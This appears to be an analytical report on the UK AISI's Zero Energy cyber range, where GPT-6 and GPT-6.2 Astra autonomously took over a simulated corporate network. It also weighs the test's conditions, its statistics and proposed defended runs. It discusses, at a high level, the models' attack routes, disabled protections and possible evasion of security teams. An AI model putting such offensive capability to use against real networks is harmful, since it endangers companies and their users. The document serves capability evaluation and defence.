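Zero Energy, the range AISI reported on in December, separated the leading models again. Sol, which had nearly completed The Last Ones, never solved it, while both of OpenAI's newer models always did. Stronger fixed defences can therefore distinguish strong models without a live opponent, at least for a while.

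But GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100% on the new range, so only their speed and cost distinguish them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

### What the models did on Zero Energy

Zero Energy, which AISI built with the US security company SpecterOps, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows computers are split into three separately administered groups, for the office, network management and research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route for the attacker to find.

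The models began on a computer connected to the network, without a password for any of its accounts. Their goal was to obtain the password hash of the research group's main administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that Windows sometimes accepts in place of the password, so anyone who has this one can control the research computers. Help Net Security reports that AISI gave the models only this objective.

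| Model | Runs solved | Exact 95% interval | Median time per success | Median cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Depends on the number of attempts | – | – |

Mathur reports that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Leaving that run out is reasonable if the fault was unrelated to the model. Counting it as a failure changes little, since the interval for 11 successes in 12 attempts is 62% to almost 100%.

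The models treated the task as a research problem, forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of greater independence. That inference is only partly sound, because the earlier ranges had planted attack routes, so models had less need for original research. A better comparison would be with Sol's attempts on Zero Energy, where the need for research was the same.

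AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The forecast was wrong, but a mistake in setting up the network had made it easier than AISI intended, so it is hard to tell how far AISI had misjudged the models' abilities.

### Which way each condition pushes

A reader may want to know how the models would do against a well-run company of similar size with its own security team. Some of the test's conditions make it easier than attacking such a company, and others make it harder.

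| Condition on Zero Energy | Effect on the models' success |
| --- | --- |
| No operations centre, and no person or AI responded to incidents | Raises it |
| AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard | Raises it |
| A router error gave the models a better starting position | Raises it |
| The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards | Raises it, unless the company also patches slowly |
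| The models needed only one password hash | Raises it, compared with stealing data unnoticed |
| OpenAI's safeguards were off | Raises it, compared with the public versions |
| Endpoint protection was on | None, if the company has a similar product |
| No person helped the models | Lowers it |
| The budget was limited and the supporting software could have been better | Lowers it |
| The internet was off | Probably lowers it |
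| There were no employees to trick and no neglected old systems | Lowers it |
| There were no cloud services | Unclear |

Counting the rows in each direction would be meaningless because some conditions matter far more than others. Three of the conditions that helped the models are worth examining more closely.

Credential Guard keeps stored login secrets in a part of the computer that even an administrator of that computer can't normally read. Without it, an intruder who takes over one machine can often collect the secrets of people who have logged in there and use them on the next machine. AISI turned it off because it did not work well on a simulated computer running inside another simulated computer. How much this helped the models depends on whether their routes relied on secrets taken from memory. If they did, Credential Guard might have stopped the models, or might only have forced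 them to look for another route.

The router error let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. AISI calls this position "assumed compromise", meaning the test began as if a break-in had already succeeded, although the models still had no passwords. The result is therefore poor evidence that the models could have got in from outside.

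Real companies also make configuration mistakes, and an attacker deserves credit for finding one. But nobody knows how often real companies make this one, and AISI did not intend to test it. The error also undermines a comparison between the models and human experts. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design beforehand and found no complete route to the goal. The models then found one, but in a network whose router did not match that design.

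The disabled safeguards matter less than they may seem to, because working safeguards would probably hinder a criminal using the public version of Astra but not somebody running an equally capable open-weight model. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects such models during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open models lag by four to six months. That date is uncertain, because when AISI measured the lag in July, it warned that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

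### "A floor, not a ceiling"

AISI calls its findings a conservative estimate, to be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair when applied to what the models can do when nobody responds. With a larger budget, better software or a human partner, the models might solve harder networks, or solve this one faster.

On this network, a security team that helped at all could only have lowered the success rate, so 12 out of 12 is biased upward as an estimate for a defended company and is not a minimum. Better elicitation could not have raised the measured rate, which was already 100%, and even if the true rate was at the bottom of the interval, it could have added at most 26 percentage points.

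Elicitation would still matter indirectly. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of its median time and cost. If better tools made most runs that quick, defenders would have much less time to respond, and the response loss would shrink.

### What 12 out of 12 can tell us

A model whose true success rate is below 100% can still succeed twelve times in a row. At a true rate of 90%, this would happen in 28% of twelve-attempt experiments (0.9¹² = 0.28). The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 74% to 100%. Its lower end is the rate p at which twelve straight successes would happen only 2.5% of the time (p¹² = 0.025, so p = 73.5%).

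The interval covers only chance variation between repeats of the same test. All 12 runs used the same network, with the same router error and the same protections off, so none of these affects the width of the interval. If every success depended on the error, the success rate on a repaired network could be zero, even though zero is far outside the interval.

Comparing the models requires fewer assumptions because AISI tested them on the same range. AISI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts Sol made, but this hardly matters for the ranking. Even if Sol had made only three, the difference between 12 successes in 12 attempts and none in three would have a p-value of about 0.002.

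A claim that Sol is unable to solve the range depends heavily on the number of attempts. After three failures, Sol's true success rate could still be as high as 71%, the upper end of the 95% interval. After 12 failures the limit would be 26%, and even that would apply only to Sol with the budget and tools it had. The Astra successes make Sol's failure more informative. A failure on a range with no planted route might mean that no route exists, but the newer models found one.

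### Which claims hold up

The table below applies the earlier distinctions between kinds of claim to Zero Energy.

| Claim | Does the test support it? |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra can take over this network, as AISI set it up, without human help | Yes, and it probably succeeds at least three times in four |
| Both Astra models are better at this than Sol | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds more often than GPT-6 Astra | No, since neither failed a completed run |
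| GPT-6.2 Astra is faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra | Yes on this range, where its median time and cost were well under half |
| The models could have broken in from outside | No, because of the router error |
| The models can reliably take over hardened companies | No, because AISI tested one small network with some protections off |
| The models can evade or outrun a capable security team | No, because there was no such team |
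| Some real company networks would fall to the models | Partly, and only with other evidence about those networks |

Haigh refused to draw two of these conclusions. In a companion post, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), he told organisations that the risk had changed for all of them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he added that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

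He was right both times, for different reasons. AISI would need to test a sample of hardened organisations to justify "reliably" and "any", and would need to include a defending team to justify the claim about evasion. Adding defenders to this one network could fix only the second problem, and testing more undefended networks could fix only the first.

GPT-6 Astra's evasion score barely changed in Irregular's tests, which also supports his caution. Those tests did not include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be better at hiding.

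Haigh made one claim that goes beyond the test. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. AISI's result alone can't support this, because the test included no real companies. But Haigh based the claim on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, and he noted that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones. If a model always takes over a fairly secure network when nobody responds, it would be surprising if it never succeeded against less secure companies that don't watch their networks.

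The evidence is good enough to support "some share," which is a weak claim. Turning it into a percentage would require data on how many British companies resemble Zero Energy and how well they are monitored.

Haigh also expects that defenders could detect such attacks, although this helps only if they react in time. Detection seems likely for runs that last many hours and involve repeated experiments on protected services. But this is a prediction based on experience, because AISI's success rates don't show when a competent analyst would have noticed anything.

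### The most useful extra arm

AISI plans to change Zero Energy so that models start from two positions, one outside the network and one inside. This will show whether models can get in without the router error. The change is worth making, but it won't address Haigh's second refusal, which concerns the question most large organisations need answered.

Runs with live defenders would be more informative. The defenders would watch the alerts that the endpoint protection already produces. They would get no head start and would have to keep the company's services running. GPT-6.2 Astra is the best attacker to use because it succeeded in every run without defenders.

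Twelve defended runs would be enough to detect a large effect. Compared with 12 successes out of 12, 7 or fewer would be a statistically significant drop (p = 0.04 for exactly 7), but 8 would not (p = 0.09). The attacker's tokens would cost about $2,000 in total, based on the median cost of an undefended run. Keeping one person on watch would take about 185 hours and cost $11,000, at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues gave for a professional tester. A realistic team would cost several times that, but this would still add only modestly to the cost of a range that took five months to build.

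If the defenders stopped all 12 attacks, the success rate against that team would probably be below 26%, at least 74 points lower than the 100% measured in the uncontested test. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded all 12 times, Haigh could no longer say there was no evidence of a model beating a capable team. A mixed result would be harder to interpret, but the times would help. For example, a team that took 12 hours on average to shut the attacker out would lose to the fastest runs and stop many of the others, so the organisation would know it needed to respond faster.

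If AISI repaired the router, switched on Credential Guard and added defenders all at once, it could not tell which change had caused a lower score. It could add defenders while leaving the network's faults in place, and compare those runs with the 12 it already has. Or it could repair the network first, then run the test again both with and without defenders. The second option is better if AISI has the resources, because few organisations care how well a security team defends a network with that particular router error.

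In the meantime, if AISI kept the logs of the 23 successful runs, it could try a log replay on them. If the first alert that analysts would have acted on usually came in the first hour, the 100% success rate would be a poor guide to how the model would do against companies that respond quickly. Even a good team might have been too late if that alert usually came after the model had the administrator's hash.
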